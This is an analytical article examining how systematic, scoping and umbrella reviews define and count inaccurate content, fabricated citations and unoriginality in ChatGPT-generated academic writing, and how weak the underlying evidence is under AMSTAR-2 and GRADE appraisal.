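# Accuracy, originality and hallucination in AI-generated writing: what systematic reviews report and how strong the evidence is

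## What do the reviews mean by inaccurate, unoriginal and hallucinated content?

AI-generated academic and professional writing is text that a computer program drafts, in whole or in part, for journal articles, theses, reports, court filings and similar documents. The practice spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Reviews of the early literature began to appear by March 2023. These and later reviews repeatedly complain that the text contains errors, cites sources that do not exist, lacks originality and rests on limited knowledge. Each complaint covers more than one fault, and reviewers have not always distinguished between them.

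ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Resnik and Hosseini (2026) describe the process in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*. Developers break trillions of words into small units, and training gives each unit a position in an abstract space. Units that tend to occur together are close to one another in this space, so "dog" is near "puppy" and far from "dinosaur". The model also learns to predict sequences of words. To write an answer, it predicts the next unit, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This basic procedure has no step for checking whether a statement is true or a book exists, though many current products add a web search.

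Most of the reviewed evidence concerns ChatGPT. Sallam (2023), in *ChatGPT Utility in Healthcare Education, Research, and Practice*, searched two databases for the word "ChatGPT" in February 2023 and ended with 60 records. Three years later, 16 of the 18 studies that Shopovski (2026) collected in *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Writing* still tested ChatGPT or the GPT models behind it. The reviews' findings about "generative AI" therefore usually come from one company's product, and often from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models.

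### What each kind of review can establish

A systematic review finds, selects and summarises studies by a stated, repeatable method. It normally asks a narrow question and rates the quality of the studies it includes. Reviewers can combine the results into one estimate if the studies measured the same thing in comparable ways, but on this subject they often cannot. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to reduce errors, rated only 11 as high quality, and did not pool the results because the designs, outcomes and metrics differed too much.

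A scoping review maps what people have studied. It covers a broader question than a systematic review and may include opinion pieces and other reviews alongside experiments. According to *Scoping reviews*, a 2021 paper on the method, reviewers do not usually need to assess how sound each source is. They still have to search for and select sources by stated rules, unlike in a traditional literature review, which *Systematic review or scoping review?*, a 2018 guide, describes as relying heavily on the author's existing knowledge. A scoping review can therefore show that a concern is widespread in the literature but not that it is correct, and the evidence for it may be thin. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, included 21 sources, of which five were empirical studies and 16 were reviews, conceptual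 papers or opinion. Raitskaya and Tikhonova (2025) gathered 56 publications for *The 2025 Landscape of Generative AI in Scholarly Writing and Publishing*, and about half of them were themselves reviews.

An umbrella review includes only systematic reviews, so it can show whether reviewers who worked separately reached the same conclusion. Researchers usually rate each included review with a checklist such as AMSTAR-2. The main risk is double counting, because if three reviews all include the same small experiment from 2023, its one finding looks like three. Abdellatif, Dadam and colleagues (2025), in *A step-by-step guide for conducting an umbrella review*, recommend showing the overlap in a grid with a row for every study and a column for every review.

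A review's label is only a rough guide to its contents. Sallam's review is systematic in its title and search method, but in practice it maps opinion from ChatGPT's first weeks. Of its 60 records, 19 were editorials or letters and another 20 were preprints (papers posted before peer review), and Sallam extracted the benefits and risks each record listed.

### False statements, unsupported statements and "hallucination"

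A sentence in AI-generated writing can be false, or it can lack support in the document the model had to work from, and either fault can occur without the other. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a trial report that gives 200 patients. If the model writes 400, the sentence is both false and unsupported. If the model adds that regulators approved the drug in 2019, and they did, the sentence is true but unsupported, because the report contains nothing about approval. If the report itself has the dose wrong and the model repeats it, the sentence is false but supported. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, a 2026 report, calls content that contradicts verifiable knowledge a "factual" hallucination and content that departs from the source or the instructions a "faithfulness" hallucination.

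Researchers first used "hallucination" for text that was unfaithful to a source, then extended it to false statements about the world and later to conflicts with instructions or logic (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*). Many now also require the error to look plausible or be stated with confidence. Kim and colleagues want researchers to use the strictest definition, under which a model that answers "I am not sure, but maybe" and gets it wrong has expressed uncertainty and has not hallucinated. Only 35% of the 91 technical papers they audited defined the term as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Because definitions differ, a cautious model that often declines to answer will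 score badly in one study and well in another.

*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) searched 14 databases for definitions of hallucination and found no consistent use of the term. As a remedy, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone testing for hallucination should state what they are checking the output against. That seems right. The term could then broadly mean fluent, plausible output that is false or unsupported by its source, as long as each study specifies which of the two it measured.

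The reviews seldom separate inaccurate content from hallucinated content. Basu and Huynh define hallucination as output unfaithful to "its training data, provided context, or ground truth". These are three different tests, and output that repeats an error in the training data can be faithful to that data but false. Heydari and Alavi include inaccurate, unsupported and fabricated information in their definition, although they warn that the lack of an agreed definition makes it hard to compare studies or estimate how common the problem is. Sallam lists "hallucination" and "incorrect content" as separate risks in the method but reports a single count for inaccurate information. *Advantages and Limitations of ChatGPT in Healthcare*, a 2025 scoping review, groups gaps in specialist knowledge, plausible wrong answers and the inability to judge uncertainty under "knowledge limitations and accuracy",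 so readers cannot tell from the category how many of the underlying papers reported a false statement.

### Three checks on a reference

References are easier to define because a cited work either exists or does not, but "incorrect citations" in a review may still mean any of three faults. A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. A reference error cites a real work with wrong details, such as the author, year or identifier. In a failure of citation support, the source is real and correctly described but does not back the sentence that cites it.

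Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, turn these into a sequence of checks for journal editors. The editor first checks whether the cited work exists, then whether its details match the authoritative record, and finally whether it supports the specific claim, including the population, direction and strength of the finding.

These checks can be applied to an invented citation from Resnik and Hosseini. A manuscript credits Kuhn with the view that people trust science more when researchers keep to ethical rules, and cites Thomas Kuhn, *The Ethics of Science and Technology in the 20th Century*, University of Chicago Press, 1998. The entry looks plausible because Kuhn was a well-known philosopher of science and the press is real. The first check, a search of library catalogues and the publisher's list, fails because Kuhn never wrote such a book. The second and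 third checks can't be done, because there is no record to compare the details with and no text to read. The reference therefore doesn't support the claim about public trust, whether or not the claim is true.

Small changes to the example produce the other two faults. If the author had cited "Tomas Kuhn, 1963" for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, to support the claim that science sometimes advances through revolutions, the book would exist and would back the claim, but the name and year would be wrong (the book came out in 1962). If the author had cited the 1962 book correctly, but to support a claim about ethical standards, the citation would pass the first two checks and fail the third, because Kuhn made no claims about research ethics in that book.

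Some checks are easier to automate than others. Jung and colleagues rate the scope for automation as high when a reference has an identifier, but as low to moderate for citation support, because a person has to read the source. This probably explains why the largest audits count works that cannot be found but do not check citation support. Automated checks for whether a work exists also make mistakes. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of them problematic. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. A tool may fail to find a reference because it is a book or website, or because it is badly formatted.

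The line between a fabricated reference and a reference error is not always clear. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, one reference had a real title and the correct venue, but every author was wrong. The auditors counted it as hallucinated. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 111 million references, looked only for titles that do not exist, so it would not have flagged this reference. The 2026 *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues probably would not have flagged it either, because, according to Badalova and Mayr, a reference had to have both mismatched details and a title missing from the major databases.

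### Four senses of "lack of originality"

Originality is the loosest of these terms. A text can be called unoriginal because its wording is copied, which plagiarism software measures as textual overlap. It can also lack novelty, repeating an existing argument or hypothesis in new words. Another complaint is homogenisation, where outputs resemble one another. If thirty students ask a chatbot for an essay on the same question, all thirty essays may make the same points in the same order, even if none matches anything in print. Finally, the person who signs a paper may have supplied neither the wording nor the idea, even if both are new, and this can't be detected from the text alone.

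The reviews switch between these senses of originality without saying so. Sallam counts plagiarism and lack of originality separately, and the review's summary of one preprint, a literature review written with ChatGPT, lists "low risk of plagiarism" as a benefit and "lack of originality" as a drawback. These contradict each other only if both phrases refer to wording. Shopovski's discussion of originality covers derivative prose, repetitive research proposals and the objection that recombined material is not "new science". Raitskaya and Tikhonova group originality with authorial voice and the nature of authorship, which is closer to asking what the author contributed. A plagiarism score would measure very little of what these reviews discuss as originality.

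### Mention count, generation rate and prevalence

The percentages in this literature do not all measure how often a fault occurs. A mention count is the number of publications in a review that raise a concern. A generation rate is the share of a model's raw outputs that contain the fault, which researchers measure by prompting the model and checking its responses. Prevalence is the share of published or filed documents, or of their references, that contain the fault after people have used and checked the output. These three measures give very different figures for problems with references.

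| Quantity | What researchers count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mention count | Publications that raise the concern | 10 of the 60 records in Sallam's review (16.7%) mentioned inaccurate or inadequate referencing |
| Generation rate | Raw outputs of a model | 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated in one test that Jung and colleagues cite |
| Prevalence | References or documents in circulation | About 0.39% of references in preprints on the arXiv server in August 2025, by Zhao and colleagues' estimate |

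The number of papers that mention a fault does not show how often it occurs. Every editorial may repeat a warning about a rare event, and no paper will mention a fault that nobody has noticed. *Identification and Categorization of the Top 100 Articles*, a 2025 analysis of papers on language models, found that 38 of 43 medical papers (88%) discussed ChatGPT's limitations. That percentage does not measure how often ChatGPT fails.

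The generation rate is higher than the prevalence for two main reasons. First, Zhao and colleagues note that prompting experiments, for which they report rates from 19.9% to 91.4%, leave out the human who might catch the error, so these rates are probably an upper bound. Second, many references in a published paper never came from a model. Suppose a model invents 20 of every 100 references it writes, authors take a tenth of their references from it, and they catch nine in ten of the invented ones. Out of 1,000 references, 100 come from the model, 20 of those are invented, and two remain in the published papers. A generation rate of 20% is therefore consistent with a prevalence of about 0.2%.

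Prevalence also depends on whether a study counts papers or references. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, out of roughly 2.5 million papers and 97.1 million references that they could verify. That comes to about one paper in 880, or one reference in 24,000.

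## Where does the list of concerns come from?

All four complaints appear together in the abstract of Sallam's review, which *Healthcare* published on 19 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. The abstract reports that 58 of 60 records stated some concern, then lists the concerns without a number for each. Someone who reads only the abstract therefore cannot tell that 20 records mentioned inaccurate content and only four mentioned lack of originality.

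### How one author reduced 280 records to 60

Sallam worked alone. The searches closed on 16 February 2023 and returned 42 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, and 238 from Google Scholar. Sallam removed 40 duplicates, 32 records in languages other than English, 80 that were off topic and 18 from newspapers, blogs and similar sources. That left 110 to read in full. Sallam then excluded another 41 as off topic and nine for lack of access, which left 60.

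The review included any kind of academic publication that discussed ChatGPT in healthcare or academic writing. Many were editorials, letters and preprints, and one was even an opinion article that Hallsworth and colleagues submitted before ChatGPT was released. The method had no step for rating the quality of the records or for separating risks that had been measured from those that had only been predicted.

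| Concern | Records that mention it | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Any concern | 58 | 96.7% |
| Incorrect or inaccurate information | 20 | 33.3% |
| Plagiarism | 14 | 23.3% |
| Inaccurate or inadequate references | 10 | 16.7% |
| Knowledge limited to before 2021 | 6 | 10.0% |
| Lack of originality | 4 | 6.7% |

Most of the records (51) also described benefits. The most common was help with academic writing, which appeared in 31.

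The review also has three tables that summarise each record in its own row, so anyone can check the counts. The rows match the totals for records with any concern, plagiarism, references and limited knowledge, but not those for originality and inaccurate content. Five rows list originality as a problem, not four, and about 27 describe wrong or inaccurate content, not 20. Sallam does not explain either difference. The methods section lists 13 categories of risk to look for, and neither originality nor limited knowledge is among them, so Sallam probably added both while reading.

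Sallam's review contains at least one clear error, which a second reader might have caught. In the row for a *Nature* editorial, Sallam wrote that the journal would accept language models as authors, but the review's discussion correctly lists *Nature* among the journals that oppose this.

### Lack of originality: two tests and three opinions

Three of the five records that name originality are opinion or guidance. Thorp (2023) set out a policy for the *Science* journals in *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*. Authors in these journals sign a licence certifying that their work "is an original", and Thorp argued that text from ChatGPT breaks this condition because it is plagiarised from ChatGPT. By that definition, everything ChatGPT writes is unoriginal, however new the wording or idea, so there is no rate to measure. Thorp also gave ChatGPT an exam and a final project from a university class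 on science denial. It did well on factual answers and less well on scholarly writing, but this was an informal trial with no scores, and Thorp did not report checking the text for copying.

In *ChatGPT Is Shaping the Future of Medical Writing*, an editorial in *Radiology*, Kitamura (2023) argued that ChatGPT's writing will be repetitive and lack the creativity of a human author because the model learns from earlier text. This prediction is reasonable, but Kitamura did not test it. Kitamura also warned that ChatGPT would often copy phrases or whole sentences from other documents, and wondered whether journals would see plagiarism scores rise, which was still unknown in February 2023.

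The third is a preprint by Aczel and Wagenmakers. Sallam describes it as a guide to using ChatGPT transparently and records its concern only as "issues of originality". This vague wording may be why the total is four rather than five.

Aydın and Karaarslan (2022), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Generated Literature Review*, tested ChatGPT's writing on digital twins in healthcare (virtual copies of patients, organs or hospitals). They collected abstracts from 2020 to 2022 through Google Scholar, had ChatGPT paraphrase them, and asked it two general questions about the topic. They then ran the whole article, without its bibliography, through the plagiarism checker iThenticate, which matched 40% of it to existing documents. The paraphrased abstracts had very high matches. ChatGPT's direct answers had low matches, though still higher than the parts the researchers wrote themselves. The researchers concluded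 that ChatGPT does not produce original text when it paraphrases.

The test measured textual overlap in a rewriting task and did not examine whether ChatGPT can produce a new idea. ChatGPT paraphrased the abstracts so closely that one passage still reads "In this article, we provide an overview". Sallam's table lists this paper as having a "low risk of plagiarism", which fits the direct answers but not the paraphrased abstracts that made up most of the generated text. Aydin, Karaarslan and colleagues returned to the topic in *Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2025) with newer models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini. They again found strong overlap with the original texts, this time in meaning, and still listed plagiarism as a concern.

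In the other test, *Better by You, better than Me?* (Bašić, Banovac and colleagues, 2023), 18 master's students in forensic science at the University of Split in Croatia wrote an essay on biometric identification, nine with ChatGPT's help and nine without. Plagiarism software flagged an average of 11.87% of the text in the ChatGPT group and 9.96% in the control group. The standard deviations were about 13 and 10 percentage points, so with nine students in each group, the difference of under two points could easily be due to chance.

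Bašić and colleagues also scored the similarity of every pair of essays from 0 (no shared wording) to 1 (identical). The median was 0.002, and the highest score, 0.054, was for two essays written without ChatGPT. They did not expect such tools to make students' assignments or published work less original, and saw "no reason for a major concern" about academic use, though they acknowledged that the sample was too small to generalise from. Sallam's table nevertheless lists the paper's risks as plagiarism and lack of originality, and counts it towards the plagiarism total just as it would an editorial warning of plagiarism. The totals therefore don't show that Bašić and colleagues were reassured by their results.

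### Incorrect citations: proof that it happens, but no rate

The evidence on references is better because several people had seen the problem firsthand. Sallam relies mainly on two case reports that doctors wrote with ChatGPT for a contest run by the medical journal *Cureus*.

In *Use of ChatGPT in Academic Publishing*, Manohar and Prasad (2023) asked ChatGPT to generate text and references for a case report on a 24-year-old woman with HIV and lupus. The prose was fluent and the references were correctly formatted, but the text was not scientifically accurate, some references appeared twice, and most "did not actually link to any real work". The paper does not report how many references there were or how many were false. Manohar and Prasad also asked ChatGPT why it should not be used in scientific publishing, and judged the three reasons it gave valid.

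Akhter and Cooper (2023) used the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT to write a general introductory summary for *Acute Pulmonary Edema After Hyperbaric Oxygen Treatment* and to help with proofreading. They checked the summary against the literature and confirmed it, but when they asked ChatGPT for its sources, it cited works that do not exist. They did not report a rate of fabricated citations.

Two cases are enough to show that ChatGPT could invent references in early 2023, but not how often it did so, which other researchers measured in later experiments. The contest may also have affected what people wrote, since it asked them to evaluate the tool and a striking failure makes a better report than an uneventful draft.

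The ten records in this count do not all describe the same fault. In three of them, Lubowitz, Cahan and Treutlein, and Rao and colleagues complain that ChatGPT gave no references, not that it gave false ones. Thorp mentions a citation to a nonexistent study, but as an example already in circulation. The count leaves out Kitamura's editorial, which contains one of the clearest early descriptions of a fabricated reference. It describes examples posted on social media in which the journal and authors were real, but the article title was made up and the identifier led to an unrelated paper. Sallam's row for the editorial lists inaccurate content but does not mention references. One news article among the 60 is credited with reporting "decent references" as one of ChatGPT's strengths.

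### Limited knowledge: a known date limit

The count of six for "limited knowledge" covers only ChatGPT's training cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing, not a lack of expertise. The review's results section gives the cutoff as "before 2021", while most of the table rows give it as "up to 2021", a difference of as much as a year.

The six records are an editorial on cardiovascular nursing, recommendations from the World Association of Medical Editors, a communication on medical education, two studies that put medical questions to ChatGPT, and Akhter and Cooper's case report. As Sallam describes them, none was designed to test the cutoff. Gilson and colleagues measured ChatGPT's performance on a US medical licensing exam, Yeo and colleagues measured it on questions about liver disease, and both list the cutoff among their caveats. Akhter and Cooper encountered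 it when they wanted help with the discussion section and ChatGPT could not reach the relevant literature.

The complaint was well founded for the ChatGPT of early 2023, which lacked recent information because of how OpenAI had trained it. None of the six records, as the review summarises them, estimates how many of the errors in ChatGPT's writing came from this lack.

### Inaccurate content and the missing count for hallucination

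Sallam planned to record hallucination separately from incorrect content, but the results section gives no number for hallucination. About 27 table rows describe wrong content, and six of them use the word "hallucination". Removing those six leaves about 21, which is close to the reported 20. Sallam may therefore have counted hallucination separately and left the figure out of the text. If so, the total for all false content should be nearer to 27 than to 20.

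About 12 of those 27 rows summarise editorials or letters. Some of the others summarise tests, but few of these involved academic writing. Huh compared ChatGPT with Korean medical students on a parasitology exam, where it scored lower and gave plausible explanations for its wrong answers. Duong and Solomon compared it with people on genetics questions, and their row lists rapid, accurate responses as a benefit and plausible explanations for wrong answers as a risk. Jeblick and colleagues had it simplify radiology reports. Errors in these tasks are a reason to suspect errors in a literature review or a discussion section, but they don't show how often those would occur.

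The 20 records are also not all independent of one another. Thorp and Kitamura both quote OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The row for the medical editors' recommendations lists "incorrect or non-sensical answers", which looks like the same sentence, so three of the mentions may come from one company's disclaimer. Kitamura's editorial comments on an article by Biswas and repeats concerns from it, and both are among the 60. At least five other records report conversations with ChatGPT, so some of the risks in their rows may have come from ChatGPT itself, such as the "possibility of inaccurate information" in an editorial that D'Amico and colleagues asked it to write.

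### Why 6.7% is not a rate of unoriginal text

The 6.7% for lack of originality means that four of the 60 publications mentioned it. Aydın and Karaarslan found that 40% of their article matched existing text, which counts as one mention. It would also have counted as one if they had found 5% or 90% and called the text unoriginal. Thorp's argument about a licence counts as one too, although it includes no measurement.

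The other 56 records don't show that ChatGPT's writing is original either. Many of them dealt with exams, drug discovery, data security or whether a program can be an author, which gave their writers no reason to examine the wording of its output. The counts also can't be used to rank the problems, because they depend on what the writers had reason to discuss. Inaccuracy is mentioned five times as often as lack of originality, but medical writers have more reason to worry about errors because errors can harm patients.

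A count of concerns also leaves out favourable results. Kumar gave ChatGPT five topics and checked the answers with plagiarism software. Sallam's table lists the findings as "original, precise, and accurate responses", along with superficial content and inaccurate references. Benoit used ChatGPT to write short clinical cases for teaching, and the table lists "plagiarism-free text" as a benefit. Because Sallam recorded the favourable results as benefits, they don't reduce the number of records that raise plagiarism or lack of originality.

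Of the five records that name originality, only two come close to measuring how often the text is unoriginal. Aydın and Karaarslan measured overlap in wording in one article, and Bašić and colleagues measured it in 18 essays.

### Stated limitations and the case for a fast review

Sallam states six limitations. The records varied in quality, and a third had not been peer reviewed. The review left out work in other languages and nine records behind paywalls. The literature was growing so fast that new reviews would soon be needed, and a single author had done all the screening and interpretation. Sallam recommended that future reviews be collaborative. These limitations are fair, but they omit the one that matters most for anyone citing the list, which is that the review counts an editorial's prediction and an experiment's result as one record each.

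There was still a good case for working quickly. *A SWOT (Strengths, Weaknesses, Opportunities, and Threats) Analysis of ChatGPT*, a review from late 2023, reports that ChatGPT had passed 100 million users by January 2023. Some publications had already listed it as an author, and the *Science* journals announced their ban on AI-generated text on 26 January. Editors and universities were making rules within weeks, so a survey of their colleagues' fears was more useful to them in March than a careful appraisal would have been a year later. There were also few experiments to appraise. Sallam's PubMed search found 42 records, few enough for one person to read, whereas the SWOT analysis counted more than 1,250 for 2023 by the time of writing.

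However, the review began to go out of date as soon as its search closed. Three days later, *Cureus* published another entry from its contest, *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT* (Alkaissi and McFarlane, 2023). Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT to write about the causes of two rare conditions and documented what it got right and wrong, which is closer to a test of scientific writing than most of the 60 records that Sallam included.

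## Do later reviews agree, and how reliable are they?

Later reviewers mostly repeat the complaints in Sallam's abstract. Of the five reviews compared below, three report inaccurate or invented references, and a fourth lists misinformation as a challenge. But the agreement is looser than it looks, because reviewers use the same words for different faults and many of the tests they collected used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

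Raitskaya and Tikhonova (2024) searched only Scopus and kept 44 documents for *Appliances of Generative AI-Powered Language Tools in Academic Writing*, the forerunner of their 2025 review. Salman, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) also kept 44, from 3,777 records in three databases, for *Systematic analysis of generative AI tools integration in academic research*, but they excluded editorials, letters and preprints. Hidayatullah, Suryati and colleagues (2025) selected 34 of 1,024 records for *A systematic literature review of artificial intelligence in academic writing*. Sanz-Tejeda, Domínguez-Oller and colleagues (2026) reviewed the largest set, 136 open-access social science articles, in *The impact of generative AI on academic reading and writing*. Shopovski accepted only peer-reviewed studies with empirical findings about a writing task, which left 18.

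For Hidayatullah and colleagues and for Sanz-Tejeda and colleagues, the last three columns of the table list the challenges in their abstracts.

| Review | Period covered | Included | Tools | Accuracy | Originality | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raitskaya and Tikhonova | 2023 to 24 October 2024 | 33 articles, 9 reviews, 2 editorials | ChatGPT, Grammarly, QuillBot and others | False or biased content, inaccurate references | No author's voice, disputed authorship | No specialist models for each discipline |
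| Salman and colleagues | January 2021 to March 2024 | 44 journal and conference articles, half of them in medicine | ChatGPT or GPT models in 41 of the 44, none newer than GPT-4 | Errors, invented content, wrong references | Plagiarism, too little original content | Outdated training data |
| Hidayatullah and colleagues | January 2023 to March 2025 | 34 titles | AI writing tools in general | "AI misinformation" | None listed | None listed |
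| Sanz-Tejeda and colleagues | 1 January 2023 to 7 March 2025 | 136 articles: surveys, experiments, interviews, case studies | Generative AI, especially ChatGPT | None listed | Plagiarism and authorship | None listed |
| Shopovski | 1 January 2023 to 1 January 2026 | 18 empirical studies | ChatGPT or GPT models in 16, Elicit and Gemini in one each | Invented references, wrong reference details | Derivative text, repetitive proposals | Shallow analysis, little detail on methods |

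### The same headings for different faults

"Limited knowledge" has changed meaning the most. In Sallam's review it meant that ChatGPT's training text stopped in 2021. Salman and colleagues keep that meaning and cite three studies for it. Raitskaya and Tikhonova mean a lack of specialist training. They follow Liu and colleagues, who doubt that a language model can write a credible research article without well-established models for individual disciplines. Shopovski complains that the analysis is shallow. A later training cutoff would fix outdated knowledge but would not by itself deepen the analysis.

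The reviews also differ in what they mean by originality. Salman and colleagues worry mainly about output that closely resembles existing work without crediting it. They also address novelty, citing Lozić and Štular, who tested six tools and found that the tools combined existing knowledge without producing original content. Raitskaya and Tikhonova focus more on the author's voice. One of their sources, Amirjalili and colleagues, compared ChatGPT's text with human academic writing and found that ChatGPT's text used clichéd language and lacked nuance.

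Raitskaya and Tikhonova report opposite claims about accuracy without weighing them. Their list of challenges includes inaccurate references, while their table of benefits includes a claim by Jarrah and colleagues that AI tools make citation errors less likely. The same table reports a survey by Malik and colleagues in which 73% of students credited AI with keeping their work unique and free of accidental plagiarism. The survey shows what students believe, so it can't be compared with measurements of copied text.

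Raitskaya and Tikhonova classified 35 of their 44 documents under ways to improve academic writing, 16 under challenges and 12 under authorship and integrity, with some documents in more than one category. By contrast, 58 of the 60 records in Sallam's review raised a concern. Much of the later literature comes from university teaching, where researchers ask whether ChatGPT helps students to write and may never check a reference, so the difference need not mean that people had stopped worrying by late 2024.

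This probably also explains why Sanz-Tejeda and colleagues report different problems. Their abstract lists over-reliance on AI, less reflection by students on their own thinking, and ethical dilemmas about plagiarism and authorship. It also reports clear improvements in students' texts, including their coherence and vocabulary. Interviews and surveys work well for finding out whether students depend on a tool, but poorly for checking whether its statements are true.

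Of the five reviews, Shopovski's best supports the complaint about references, because it excludes editorials and still finds the problem in medicine, dentistry and other fields. Its weaknesses are that Shopovski worked alone, as Sallam did, and posted it as a preprint.

Salman and colleagues scored the quality of their 44 articles. They gave each article 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, such as structured methods and new knowledge, and required a total of at least 7 out of 10. Nearly half (21) scored a perfect 10, including Alkaissi and McFarlane's paper, which tested ChatGPT on two medical conditions and has no comparison group or error rate. One criterion was whether the article met the review's rules for inclusion. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an article's results are reliable.

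All five reviews focus on academic writing by students or researchers, so their agreement is not evidence about business reports, news stories or court filings. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (2026), an umbrella review by a team at Newcastle University, comes closer to professional writing because many of its concerns come from surgeons, psychiatrists and other clinicians. But it contains little about the documents clinicians write at work. It takes its main figure, an estimate that 40% of AI-written discharge summaries contain hallucinations, from another review and does not name the model or give the number of summaries.

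### New reviews of old models

Shopovski's review covers work published up to January 2026, but 13 of its 18 studies date from 2023 or 2024. Twelve tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and no later GPT model, and three recorded the tool only as "ChatGPT". Only one, a 2026 study by Benichou, is known to have tested anything newer. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on writing a full medical article, and found better structure, reasoning and citations in the newer models. Shopovski concludes that references remain a recurring problem even though newer versions have improved, but for models after GPT-4 this conclusion rests on Benichou's study alone, which found improvement.

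The delay builds up as researchers test a model, a journal publishes the test, reviewers search for it, and another journal publishes the review. The last stage alone took about two months for Raitskaya and Tikhonova, five for Hidayatullah and colleagues (published in August 2025), nine for Salman and colleagues (who covered articles up to March 2024 and published in January 2025), and ten for Sanz-Tejeda and colleagues (published in January 2026).

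An umbrella review covers other reviews, so its evidence can be older still. The Newcastle team updated its search on 25 February 2026, but only seven of its 42 reviews date from 2025, with 28 from 2024 and seven from 2023. One of the 2023 reviews is Sallam's, so a paper published in 2026 indirectly includes editorials written in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. When the team describes outdated knowledge, it cites training cutoffs of September 2021 for GPT-3.5 and April 2023 for GPT-4.

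Reviews can also leave out details needed to interpret the original results. Shopovski reports that Athaluri and colleagues found 28 entirely fabricated references in research proposals written by ChatGPT, but does not say how many references they checked. Those 28 could be nearly all of 30 references or fewer than a tenth of 300. Shopovski does give the total for Dashti and colleagues, who found that none of 75 references matched a real publication. For Kacena and colleagues, Shopovski reports that nearly 70% of AI-generated review articles contained incorrect references, which is a share of articles, not of references. Readers can't compare these three results directly without going back to the original papers.

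### How AMSTAR-2 and GRADE work

AMSTAR-2 has 16 questions about how reviewers did their work, and appraisers answer each one with yes, partial yes or no. Seven of the questions are critical. Saito, Shimizu and Yao (2026), in *Effectiveness of non-pharmacological interventions for older adults with dementia*, an umbrella review that applies the checklist in the usual way, list what they cover:

- registering a protocol, or plan, before starting
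- searching the literature thoroughly
- justifying the exclusion of studies
- assessing the risk of bias in the included studies
- using suitable statistical methods
- allowing for the risk of bias when interpreting the results
- checking for publication bias, the tendency for some results to go unpublished

Appraisers rate a review by the number and seriousness of its flaws, not by a total score. Under the standard rule, a review with no critical flaws is rated high if it has at most one lesser weakness and moderate if it has several. One critical flaw makes the rating low, and two or more make it critically low. A review could therefore do well on 14 of the 16 questions and still be rated critically low.

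GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates the certainty of the evidence for a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and other evidence usually starts at low. Appraisers then lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, disagree with one another, address a different question, give imprecise results or suggest publication bias. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

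Appraisers normally apply GRADE to one outcome at a time, which can separate stronger findings from weaker ones within the same set of reviews. From 12 reviews, Saito and colleagues found moderate certainty that non-drug treatments reduce agitation, depression and anxiety in people with dementia, but low or very low certainty about the effects on thinking and quality of life.

The Newcastle team used GRADE differently, giving each review a single rating. All 42 reviews started at low because none rested on randomised trials. Nine stayed there and 33 dropped to very low. The team did not rate each concern separately, so the ratings don't show whether the evidence for invented references is any better than the evidence for lack of originality. It also recorded consistent results for every review, but reviewers can be consistent simply by repeating one another.

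### Forty-two reviews, none rated above low

On AMSTAR-2, the Newcastle team rated 40 of the 42 reviews critically low and two low. Sallam's was one of the 40.

The counts below come from the paper's table, which differs from the paper's text on some of the answers behind these ratings. The number of reviews in which two people screened all the records is one in the text but 16 in the table, and 16 matches the 38% printed next to the "one". The number that reported on conflicts of interest is 27 in the text and 37 in the table. The counts for protocols, searches and risk of bias differ less, and there the text leaves out reviews from 2025. The table captions also still refer to 39 reviews. The team probably added three reviews when it updated the search and did not revise all of the text.

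| Critical question | Reviews with a yes or partial yes, out of 42 | Sallam's review |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in advance | 7 | No |
| Thorough search | 12 | No |
| Excluded studies justified | 0 | No |
| Risk of bias assessed | 7 | No |
| Risk of bias considered in the interpretation | 6 | No |

The other two critical questions, on statistical methods and publication bias, apply to reviews that pool their results, and the team recorded no pooling in any of the 42. (The table has a "no" for publication bias against every review, but the two low ratings fit the standard rule only if the team ignored that answer.)

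No review justified its exclusions, so none could be rated above low. If the exclusions question did not count as critical, the two reviews rated low would rise to moderate and three others would rise from critically low to low. The other 37 would stay critically low because they have at least two other critical flaws. Of the 42 reviews, 26 fail all five questions in the table above.

Sallam's review is typical. It got a yes for having a clear question and for reporting on conflicts of interest, and a partial yes for describing the included records, probably because its tables summarise each one. Every other applicable answer was no. Eight other reviews got the same 16 answers.

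The Newcastle review reports how many reviews, rather than single papers, mention each concern. Seven mention lack of originality and four mention fabricated references, but the second figure is too low. The same passage cites a fifth review, by Sacoransky and colleagues, for fabricated references in every version of ChatGPT. The four also do not include Sallam's review, which summarises two case reports in which ChatGPT cited works that do not exist. The Newcastle team rated every review it cites for either concern critically low.

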